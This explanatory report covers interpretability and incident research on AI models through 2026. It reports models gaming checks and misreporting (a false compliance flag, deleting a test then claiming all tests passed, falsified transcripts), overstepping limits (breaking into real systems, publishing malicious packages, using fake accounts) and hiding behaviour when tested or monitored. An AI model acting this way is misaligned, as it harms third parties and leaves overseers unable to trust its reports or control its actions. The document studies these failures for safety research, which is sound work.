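When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Several of these cards also describe what researchers found when they examined the model's internals. Nobody planted a fault in these models, so the findings can't be checked against a known answer. A finding is still worth more if behavioral testing had missed it, if someone outside the company confirmed it, or if it changed what Anthropic did.

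### Suppressing test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic considered Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, its best-aligned model so far by its own measures. But Apollo Research, an outside organization that tested the model, could not rule out that it deceived so rarely partly because it recognized the tests (Fortune, 2025).

Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5 describes an experiment that addressed this doubt by examining and suppressing the model's internal features. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the company found that features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger during training. These features were active when the model read emails intended to trick it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed them by steering, the model wrote much less often that it suspected a test, and in some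 cases it misbehaved more.

Testing had detected the awareness itself, because the model sometimes wrote about it. The steering gave Anthropic some evidence of how the model would act with less suspicion, and that evidence supported Apollo's doubt.

### How often Mythos Preview recognized a test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, goes further and estimates how often the model recognized a test without mentioning it. The estimate comes from automated audits, in which an AI investigator puts the model in invented situations and tries to draw out bad behavior. The researchers first removed transcripts in which the scenario mentioned testing. They then ran an activation verbalizer just before each reply, at a point where the model often stores information about what it will write next. A grader checked whether the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned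 a test.

Neither the descriptions nor the text showed evaluation awareness in 83.0 percent of turns. Another 9.4 percent were ambiguous, and 7.6 percent showed it. In most of the turns that showed it, the model wrote nothing about a test, so someone reading only the text would have missed the awareness.

In one audit, the model played a shopping assistant on an illegal online marketplace, and the user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and wrote about the dangers of nuclear proliferation. The verbalizer described the conversation as a safety evaluation with an increasingly manipulative user. The refusal was correct, but if the model thought the purchase wasn't real, the refusal is weaker evidence of how it would treat a real smuggler.

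A rough calculation indicates how much this could distort the results. Suppose the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test, and would otherwise misbehave equally often in every turn. If m is the measured rate of misbehavior and a is the share of turns with awareness, the rate without awareness is

m / (1 − a).

If the ambiguous turns are counted as aware, a is 0.17, and the measured rate would need to be multiplied by about 1.2. Anthropic also found no unverbalized awareness in 71.3 percent of conversations. Counting all the other conversations as aware gives a factor of about 1.4. Neither correction is large enough to make a very good result alarming.

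But awareness was especially common when the model faced shutdown, had great autonomy in a high-stakes situation or came across evidence of wrongdoing. These scenarios matter most for catastrophic risk, and the correction could be much larger in them. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores in these scenarios and in the others, which is mildly reassuring.

The calculation also assumes that the verbalizer is accurate. As a control, the researchers ran it on 465 transcripts of Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, a programming tool. It indicated awareness of being tested in seven of about 2,700 turns, roughly 0.3 percent, and the model never wrote about a test. False alarms therefore seem rare in everyday programming. Anthropic acknowledges that they could be more common in dramatic conversations. A request for uranium differs from a coding session in many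 ways besides being a test, so a better control would use real conversations with high stakes.

The researchers also built a probe by comparing activations on prompts that announced a test with activations on similar prompts that didn't. Its readings were noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's judgments. Anthropic chose its four published examples, including the uranium case, from transcripts that both tools flagged, so those cases are more credible than most. But the weak correlation means that at least one of the tools is a poor measure of evaluation awareness, and the 7.6 percent figure depends on the verbalizer being the better one.

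### Steering against evaluation awareness

Whether a model recognizes that it is being tested matters for safety only if this changes what it does. To check whether it does, the researchers suppressed the recognition in an earlier version of Mythos Preview and reran the audits.

They computed three directions from pairs of contrasting prompts. One pair type described an agent that either recognizes a test or does not. Another indicated that someone was or wasn't monitoring the outputs, and the last contrasted an agent's conduct when observed and unobserved. The researchers then changed the activations at every layer to

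h − 0.1·v,

where v is one of the directions, scaled to about the size of a typical activation. This was roughly the strongest steering they could apply before the model's outputs became noticeably odd.

Steering this strongly might make a model behave worse whatever the direction represents. So the researchers also steered with directions from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

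Suppressing the test-related directions made the model write about tests less often and moderately increased its misbehavior. Cooperation with users who wanted to do harm rose most. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. The random directions had smaller or statistically insignificant effects, as did some test-related ones on particular measures. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less often than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

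This suggests that the audits made Mythos Preview look slightly safer than it was, which the audit scores alone could not have shown. The experiment also showed roughly how large the problem was, which is more useful to a developer than knowing that a problem might exist.

The result may have another explanation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's discussion of a similar experiment on that model. Anthropic suggested that asking whether a situation is a test may simply be part of how the model recognizes attempts at misuse. If so, steering weakens a defense that would also work in real use, and the audits did not overstate the model's safety. This would explain why cooperation with misuse rose most. Mowshowitz thinks this explanation should not be very hard to test. One way would be to apply the same steering while the model answers real harmful requests.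 If it cooperated more often there too, the steering would be doing more than removing the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

The steering may also have been less effective than it looked. In the Opus 4.6 experiment, it reduced what the model wrote about tests but had little effect on unverbalized awareness. The same may have happened with Mythos Preview, which could have stopped mentioning tests while still recognizing them. In that case, fully suppressing the recognition could have had a larger effect. Doctors in the CAST trial similarly mistook a drop in extra heartbeats for a sign that patients were out of danger.

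The researchers used an earlier version of the model, so the released version may respond differently, even though it came from the same training run. Elsewhere in the same inspection, they found that the effect of steering an individual feature often changed as training continued. Anthropic later repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.7, where the effect on deception was slightly larger than in previous models but still modest.

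### The false compliance marker

During training, Mythos Preview received a task with an instruction not to use macros, Python or scripts. It used macros anyway. It also set a variable named "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. Nothing else in the script used the variable.

Anyone who read the script could see that the model had broken the rule and included a false statement about it. A reader might suspect that the statement was meant to fool an automated checker, but the model had written nothing about one, and language models produce pointless lines of code for many reasons.

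The verbalizer's descriptions supported the suspicious interpretation. At the false statement, they mentioned a compliance marker for potential checkers and a trick to get past code-checking rules. At other points, they mentioned what the grader was likely to check. The descriptions therefore provided a probable motive for an act that was already visible.

Anthropic did not test whether thinking about a grader caused the model to add the line. Researchers could have suppressed the relevant direction just before that point and checked whether the line still appeared. Without such a test, we can't rule out that the verbalizer was guessing too. It is itself a language model, trained from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and activations carry much information about the surrounding text, so it could infer a motive from the rule and the false statement, much as a human reader would. Verbalizers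 helped investigators find a planted motive in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audits, so such descriptions deserve some weight, but those investigators could check their hypotheses by talking to the model.

A second case is more ambiguous. Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is not the same as modifying one. It then reported that all five tests passed and did not mention the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to grading at about 10 percent of tokens, including a worry about a penalty for deleting tests. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) showed a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for graders.

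Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer because it mentioned grading so often, and the company suggested that the SAE might be too small to have learned the relevant feature. That may be right, but the verbalizer may have kept mentioning grading partly because the prompt told the model that most of its reward would come from making the failing tests pass.

### Using features to find problems in training

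Anthropic also used internal readings to search training transcripts for problems. Researchers chose SAE features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behavior and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). They flagged a transcript if a feature's highest reading was in the top 1 percent relative to a reference set.

That rule alone would flag far too many transcripts. If each of 100 independent features exceeded its limit in 1 percent of ordinary transcripts, about 63 percent of those transcripts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) would exceed at least one limit. An automated process based on Claude therefore sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed uninteresting ones, such as those in which the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying of the remaining groups.

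One flagged transcript exposed a bug in the training task. The model had to delete some files, but the bug left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing was active while the model considered doing this. The solution was valid, so checking only the final result would have revealed nothing wrong. But rewarding the solution might have taught the model to ignore restrictions that it represented as moral.

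In another transcript, the model was supposed to complete a task in a web browser. It decided it lacked the right tools and opened the computer's application finder to run system commands instead. Features for "security bypass" and stealthy investigation were active. The transcript recorded everything the model did, but a reviewer had to know which transcript to read.

This is the clearest case of internal readings changing what Anthropic did, since the company sometimes fixed training problems that the features revealed. It published examples but no count of the problems that only the features caught, so it is hard to say whether a language model reading the same transcripts would have done as well.

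Anthropic never used the feature readings directly as a training signal. If it had penalized the model whenever a deception feature was active, the model might have learned to deceive without activating that feature, which would have made the readings less useful for detecting deception.

### When a feature's name is a poor guide

The Mythos Preview researchers found that amplifying a feature for unsafe code makes a model write more unsafe code only at some amplification strengths.

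In one transcript, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model did not have the signing credentials and reported this. When the user replied that it had managed this before, the model searched the system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from a running program's memory. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search.

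Suppressing the feature reduced searches for credentials because the model continued the task by ordinary means and did not consider looking in memory. Amplifying it also reduced them, but because the model described the task as unsafe and refused. In some other situations, moderate amplification made the bad behavior more common before stronger amplification led to refusals.

Anthropic interprets the feature as representing both the act and the fact that it is bad. A weak signal may introduce the idea of the act, while a strong one leads the model to refuse. Permanently suppressing the feature might therefore remove part of what makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Testing the feature at only one strength could also have misled researchers about what it does.

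Steering with emotion-related directions had a similarly unexpected effect. Researchers restarted real programming sessions just before the point where the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. Steering the model toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive acts more common, while steering it toward frustration or paranoia made them less common, apparently because it then stopped to think more often.

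Even an accurate feature may not reveal whether the model regards an act as wrong. In another session, a safety filter blocked Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model planned to leave the setting out and add a comment telling the user to supply it later. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, but the verbalizer described the workaround as a legitimate way to meet the request. Anthropic concluded that the model represented the workaround as getting around a check, but not as wrong.

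Internal evidence sometimes counted in the model's favor. In one session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that this was an accident. The model then deliberately submitted the leaked answer and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion. It explained this in its written reasoning, so the activations were hardly needed to establish the cover-up.

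Internal explanations were more useful in a session where the model exploited a configuration setting to gain access to files, then made the exploit erase itself. A comment in the code gave the innocent reason that this would keep later file comparisons tidy, but the verbalizer described the erasure as a way to avoid detection. Both cover-ups came from earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic has not seen this behavior in the final version.

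The internal methods helped least in explaining why some kinds of misbehavior had become more common during training. The researchers could not clearly link the changes to particular features. In some cases they found an explanation by searching the training data for key phrases or commands, which led them to examples that had rewarded very similar behavior.

### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

The compliance-marker case left open whether thinking about a grader affects what a model does. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports that awareness of graders increased during training and was lower in real use. Steering against this awareness changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. This shows that representations of graders can influence behavior, though it doesn't show what caused the false marker in the earlier model.

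Interpretability also indicated that when Mythos 5 occasionally acted recklessly or destructively, it was aware at the time that the acts were transgressive. Behavioral tests had already revealed the acts, but evidence of this awareness could help a developer choose a remedy, since a model that knows it is breaking a rule does not need the rule explained. Anthropic also found the model's written reasoning denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. If this continues, reading the chain of thought will become less informative, and internal evidence will become relatively more useful.

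Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on the model's behavior. Santos-Grueiro's mathematical bound on the gap between a model's behavior in tests and outside them provides little assurance here, because it is tight only when the model can hardly tell tests from real use.

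Later measurements addressed how awareness of a test affects a model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the internal readings connect that awareness to a specific choice the model made.

| Model | Date of system card | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or higher |
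|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | 43% |

The figures in the table trend upward, but they are not comparable with the 7.6 percent for Mythos Preview, which was measured on single turns with a different scoring method.

cheema objects that Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear how common evaluation awareness is in Mythos 5.2. The more serious complaint is that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behavior, in either direction or size. A model could respond to a suspected test by behaving better than usual, or by playing along with a scenario that it takes to be fictional. The first would make the audits too optimistic and the second too pessimistic. The judge's score also depends on a reading of the transcript and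 the internal evidence, which is weaker support for a causal claim than an intervention would be.

An outside tester supplied a rough estimate within days, without any access to internals. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment that gave Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 a task that invites cheating, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced the cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent for Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 percent for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two models are the same apart from Fable's stronger safeguards, which allow Anthropic to offer it to everyone.

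If the result is typical, a test that Fable 5.2 recognizes could understate its cheating by a factor of nearly five. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one task. Telling a model that it is being tested also differs from letting it suspect a test, because the announcement itself might act as a hint to follow the rules. Still, this simple behavioral experiment measured the effect of awareness directly, unlike the scores in the table.

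### Outside checks and Anthropic's decisions

Outside groups also examined some of these models before release, but not to verify the internal findings. METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do, assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could carry out AI research. It had ten business days of access to the model with visible reasoning, and also relied on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee (METR, 2026). METR used similar evidence for Mythos 5.2 and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers (METR, 2026). In both cases, Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

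This kind of access lets outsiders repeat behavioral tests, but they would need a model's activations to check what a feature or a verbalizer's description means. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 is low. That assessment relies on published evidence and does not replicate any of it.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, its most conspicuous release decision, largely because of behavioral evidence that the model could find and exploit serious software flaws. Interpretability influenced how Anthropic trained the model more than who could use it.

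Anthropic's ratings of alignment risk also changed during the year. In June it rated the risk from Mythos 5 as very low, and in July its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. In August its *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, and listed among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In September the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the August rating.

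Anthropic has also investigated real incidents. Its assessment covers four cases it found in which a configuration mistake connected Claude to the open internet during a cybersecurity test. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its testing of Mythos 5.

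## Reconstructing real incidents from the inside

In the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional network and was told there was no internet access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked a login, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Anthropic says its pre-release auditing had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. The auditors had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real.

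In its chain of thought, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet it had reached as a simulation. When Anthropic first disclosed the incidents in July, it inferred that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that inference, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said. The remedy depends on why Mythos 5 attacked. If it mistook real targets for part of the exercise, clearer information about its surroundings might have prevented the attack, but a model that would have attacked anyway needs different training.

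The model's stated belief also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors. The monitor flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions without access to the chain of thought, but only about 1 percent with it.

### The same evidence in and out of context

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognize signs of the real internet. Researchers took the command outputs from the incident and showed them one at a time to separate instances of the model, which judged 79 percent of the outputs to be from real systems. In its chain of thought during the incident, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in only three cases, about 1 percent of the total. It described the evidence as part of a simulation 72 percent of the time and did not address whether it was real 27 percent of the time.

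The comparison is slightly unfair because nobody asked the model this question during the incident. But even excluding responses that did not address the question, the share of cases it treated as real rises only to about 1.5 percent.

A better defense of Mythos 5 is that its instructions, which the separate instances had not seen, had ruled out internet access. Suppose those instructions justified odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of a simulation. If each output were twice as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulation, ten independent outputs would bring the odds to about even, since 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000, and the run lasted more than 1,800 actions. However, the outputs were not independent, because one very elaborate simulation could explain all of them. The 79 percent figure therefore shows that the model could recognize the signs, but not what it had concluded from them.

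The model's answers to follow-up questions are harder to explain as an honest mistake. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to publishing the package, as many as 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, even though evidence that the internet was real kept accumulating.

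The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. The model acknowledged possible harm 27 percent of the time when researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not see, and 13 percent of the time otherwise. When it admitted some risk and researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent.

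### Editing the transcript

Unlike follow-up questions, *transcript resampling* doesn't rely on the model's account of itself. Researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, change something in it, and let the model continue from there many times. This provides evidence about what would have happened if things had been different, which is what Woodward wanted from an explanation, but it uses only inputs and outputs.

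If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought its targets were simulated, signs that they were real should have made it more cautious. Anthropic added such signs, including realistic security certificates, just before the model committed to its plan. The share of continuations mentioning that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. But about 45 percent of continuations still included actions outside the test environment, roughly the same as when researchers added signs of a simulation or nothing at all.

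After reading an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never went ahead with the upload by the original route, although in 22 percent of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do it. So whether its targets were real made some difference to what the model did, but it kept going as long as the evidence was ambiguous.

Another experiment suggests that the model's own recent activity helped keep it going. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40 percent of the time when three of its own turns came between the reminder and its next action. Without a reminder, it never stopped.

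The same method pointed to a different cause in the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7. This model attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target, and it wrote that the company was real. When researchers added a record showing that the company had existed for years, the share of continuations in which the model interacted with the company's system barely changed, from 69 percent to about 67 percent. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 percent, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 apparently went ahead because it assumed it had permission, so more evidence that the company was real did little to stop it.

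Resampling can also correct an overly favorable impression. In a third incident, an internal research model stopped attacking when it recognized the name of a real company. When researchers let it continue from that point many times, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of cases. If every block of ten actions had the same independent chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43 percent of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If the decisions are closely correlated, it might carry on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

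These experiments have limits. Each continuation begins after the model has already done a great deal, so some of the bad behavior may carry over from earlier in the transcript. The researchers also relied heavily on language models to grade the results, so they are most confident in comparisons between conditions, which are less affected by a grader that is consistently too strict or lenient.

### What the activations added

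Researchers also looked for differences between what Mythos 5 wrote and its internal state. They used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and the *template lens* (T-lens), which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in a large collection of text.

In sentences that called the environment simulated, the T-lens detected signals for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of token positions, although the text itself contained no hedging. The rate in matched control text was 8.2 percent, so most of the signal was also present there.

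The NLA result looks more striking, but Anthropic reports no control for it. Mythos 5 explicitly referred to the environment as simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of them (19 percent) the NLA's descriptions indicated that it was real, a possibility the surrounding text did not raise. A control could measure how often the NLA gives the same signal when a model really is in a simulation. The word "real" is also ambiguous. One description mentioned that a real payment page had loaded, which might mean only that the page worked.

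The researchers then applied the NLA to 2,430 answers in which the model had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. They found a stable rationalization signal in 103 of them (4 percent). An answer counted as having this signal if descriptions of at least ten tokens suggested rationalization in at least three of five runs of the NLA. One description characterized the model as "building a justification for continuing".

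The NLA's description may just summarize the text the model was writing, without revealing a hidden motive. The model was in fact writing an argument that its environment was simulated, and it would probably have continued its task afterward. Generating the description five times helps remove random errors, but the NLA could summarize the text in the same way every time.

For the internal research model, Anthropic did include a comparison. In 210 answers, the model said it would not attack a real target but continued its task anyway, and 10 of these (5 percent) had a stable rationalization signal. The researchers found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and chose to stop. This does not rule out the innocent explanation, because an answer that ends in stopping contains no argument for continuing. The comparison group may also have been small,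 since only 15 other answers to this question said the model would not attack a real target. If 5 percent of answers of every kind had the signal, a group of 15 would include no answers with it about half the time.

Anthropic calls the internal evidence for Mythos 5 inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggestive. NLAs can invent details, and the T-lens gives scores only for single words. The results are useful mainly because they agree with the answers to the follow-up questions.

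| Method | Result for Mythos 5 | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Show evidence piece by piece | 79% judged real, against about 1% during the incident | The model could recognize signs of the real internet |
| Ask follow-up questions | Harm acknowledged in 13% of answers, or 27% if "private" | Its answers depended on more than the evidence |
| Edit the evidence | Statements changed, but actions did not until the evidence was unambiguous | Its doubts about the simulation did not deter it |
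| Read activations with the T-lens | Hedging signals at 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% | It may have had unstated doubts |
| Read activations with the NLA | "Real" signals at 19% of actions, rationalization signals in 4% of answers | It may have had unstated doubts or made excuses |

Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about resampling and interpretability. But the edited transcripts provide most of the evidence about what caused the attack, since they show what happened when one thing changed. The internal readings were correlational, and even without them Anthropic would have had good reason to withdraw its July claim.

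Steering could have strengthened the internal evidence. For example, researchers could have amplified the "this is real" signal and checked whether Mythos 5 stopped. If it had, that would have been causal evidence that the signal represented something relevant to the decision.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

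Two of the investigators worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. These sources did not include activations. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" never appear in the investigators' 91 pages.

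According to a passage Henry quotes, the investigators could not query the main model involved either, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not query it. The investigators therefore could not repeat Anthropic's edited-transcript experiments on it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model as an internal prototype not intended for release.

Even so, the transcripts showed that agents recognized in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned tasks, and joined in anyway. It was much harder to determine whether Mythos 5 had similar awareness. Such an admission is better evidence than an excuse, because training gives a model an incentive to make its conduct look acceptable but little incentive to falsely claim that it is breaking rules.

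However, the transcripts were not completely reliable. The agents wrongly expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they researched ways to alter them. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all small, in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated.

Henry argues that this is a reason to monitor activations, which do not depend on an agent's willingness to describe itself accurately. That is a fair argument for running probes while agents work. After an incident, investigators can usually recompute the activations from the weights and the transcript, but only if nobody has altered the transcript. Text monitoring could also have helped. In a passage Henry quotes, OpenAI says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

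METR also has an agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. Anthropic says the terms include access to transcripts and employees, but does not mention access to activations. METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report is separate. That review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on the risk report, so it does not independently check what happened in the incidents.

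### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access in its own cybersecurity tests in July. Across 122 runs with seven models, it found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real developer's project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. The developer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

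A model can accept that a website is real while treating the people on it as fictional, so it is too simple to ask whether the model believed it was in a simulation. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes Mythos 5 as writing that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real", but the model still apparently concluded that the developers were part of the test.

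AISI was more cautious about the model's beliefs than Anthropic had been in July. In August, AISI said it was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

AISI researchers later recreated the test in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. This supports Anthropic's finding that awareness of possible harm did not reliably stop the model.

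Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation. One of AISI's results supports this. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), flawed instructions in ten Mythos 5 runs prohibited the route needed for the intended solution. In seven of them, the model tried to attack that route anyway, ignoring an explicit limit regardless of what it believed about the people or systems involved.

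### Better training or test recognition?

Anthropic and AISI agree that newer Claude models behaved much better than Mythos 5 in simulated versions of these tests, but they disagree about why. In Anthropic's version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI, according to XenoSpectrum, cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognized the test.

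Some training tasks reward a model for stopping when it meets a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic left some of these out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. Researchers took a version of the model from midway through training and continued training it with more of these tasks. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the retrained version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. But they also measured this in simulated scenarios, so the training might have improved behavior mainly in situations the model recognized as tests.

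The models' written reasoning does not fit AISI's explanation very well. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, and they reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5 did. In these runs, a stated belief in a simulation was associated with more harm rather than more caution. However, the models could have suspected an evaluation without writing it down.

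Anthropic also tried the newer models on transcripts from the actual incidents, which contain outputs from the real internet. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5.1 declined to go ahead about 85 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for Mythos 5. This is evidence that Mythos 5.1 had improved, but the researchers sampled only one turn, and it was continuing a run that another model had started. The results were also mixed, since Opus 5 almost never declined at a similar point in the internal research model's transcript.

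Newer models can behave worse than older ones. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

Internal access could help settle the dispute over the Claude models. Researchers could suppress evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.1 by steering, as they did with Mythos Preview, and rerun the simulated exercise. If the rate of harmful actions rose from 33 percent toward 82 percent, AISI's explanation would become much more likely. If the rate hardly changed, that would favor better training as the explanation, provided the researchers could show that steering had removed unstated awareness and not just the model's remarks about tests.

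## Weighing the two kinds of evidence in a safety case

Suppose a developer audits the internals of a new model for a hidden objective and finds none. How much this should reassure an assessor depends on how likely a hidden objective was before the audit, how often the audit detects one when it exists, and how often it reports one when there is none. Nobody knows these numbers for a frontier model, but invented values can show how much each one matters.

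### A clean audit in numbers

In this illustration, the assessor starts with a 5 percent probability that the model has a hidden objective. The audit detects 80 percent of such objectives and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of models without one. Out of 10,000 models like this, 500 would have a hidden objective, and the audit would miss 100 of them. It would clear 9,025 of the other 9,500. So 100 of the 9,125 models with a clean result, or about 1.1 percent, would have a hidden objective.

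The 80 percent figure would probably come from tests on planted faults, which may be easier to find than natural ones. If the audit detects only 30 percent of objectives that arise naturally, it misses 350 of the 500, and the probability of such an objective after a clean result is 350/9,375, or about 3.7 percent. An assessor who considers the two detection rates equally likely should use their average, 55 percent, which gives a probability of 2.4 percent.

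The starting probability matters just as much. If it were 20 percent, a clean result from the better audit would still leave a 5 percent chance of a hidden objective.

An alarm would change the assessor's mind more than a clean result would. With the better audit, 400 of the 875 flagged models have a hidden objective, so an alarm raises the probability of one from 5 to 46 percent. An alarm from the weaker audit still raises it to 24 percent. A developer can therefore have good reason to run an audit even if its clean results are weak evidence of safety.

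Developers have little data for estimating a detection rate. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, describes four exercises that tested the company's auditing methods on deliberately misaligned models. The methods succeeded in the first three exercises and failed in the fourth, although in one of the successful exercises an automated audit missed three of ten planted quirks. If each exercise counts as one independent trial, three successes in four are compatible with any detection rate from about 19 to 99 percent, a range too wide to distinguish the better audit from the weaker one.

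### Errors that occur together

In the exercise that failed, the model put bugs in code only after several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed this, but Anthropic's monitoring detected the harmful behavior, and its training monitors flagged the data that researchers had used to create the model. The monitoring was valuable because it did not have the same weakness as the audit.

To see how much shared blind spots matter, add behavioral tests to the illustration. Suppose they miss half of all hidden objectives and, to keep the calculation simple, never raise a false alarm. If m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates of the audit and the tests, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

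P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂)).

| Correlation between misses | Hidden objectives that both miss | Probability of a hidden objective after two clean results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.55% |
| 0.25 | 15% | 0.82% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 1.1% |

With these miss rates, the correlation can be at most 0.5. At that value, the tests catch nothing that the audit misses.

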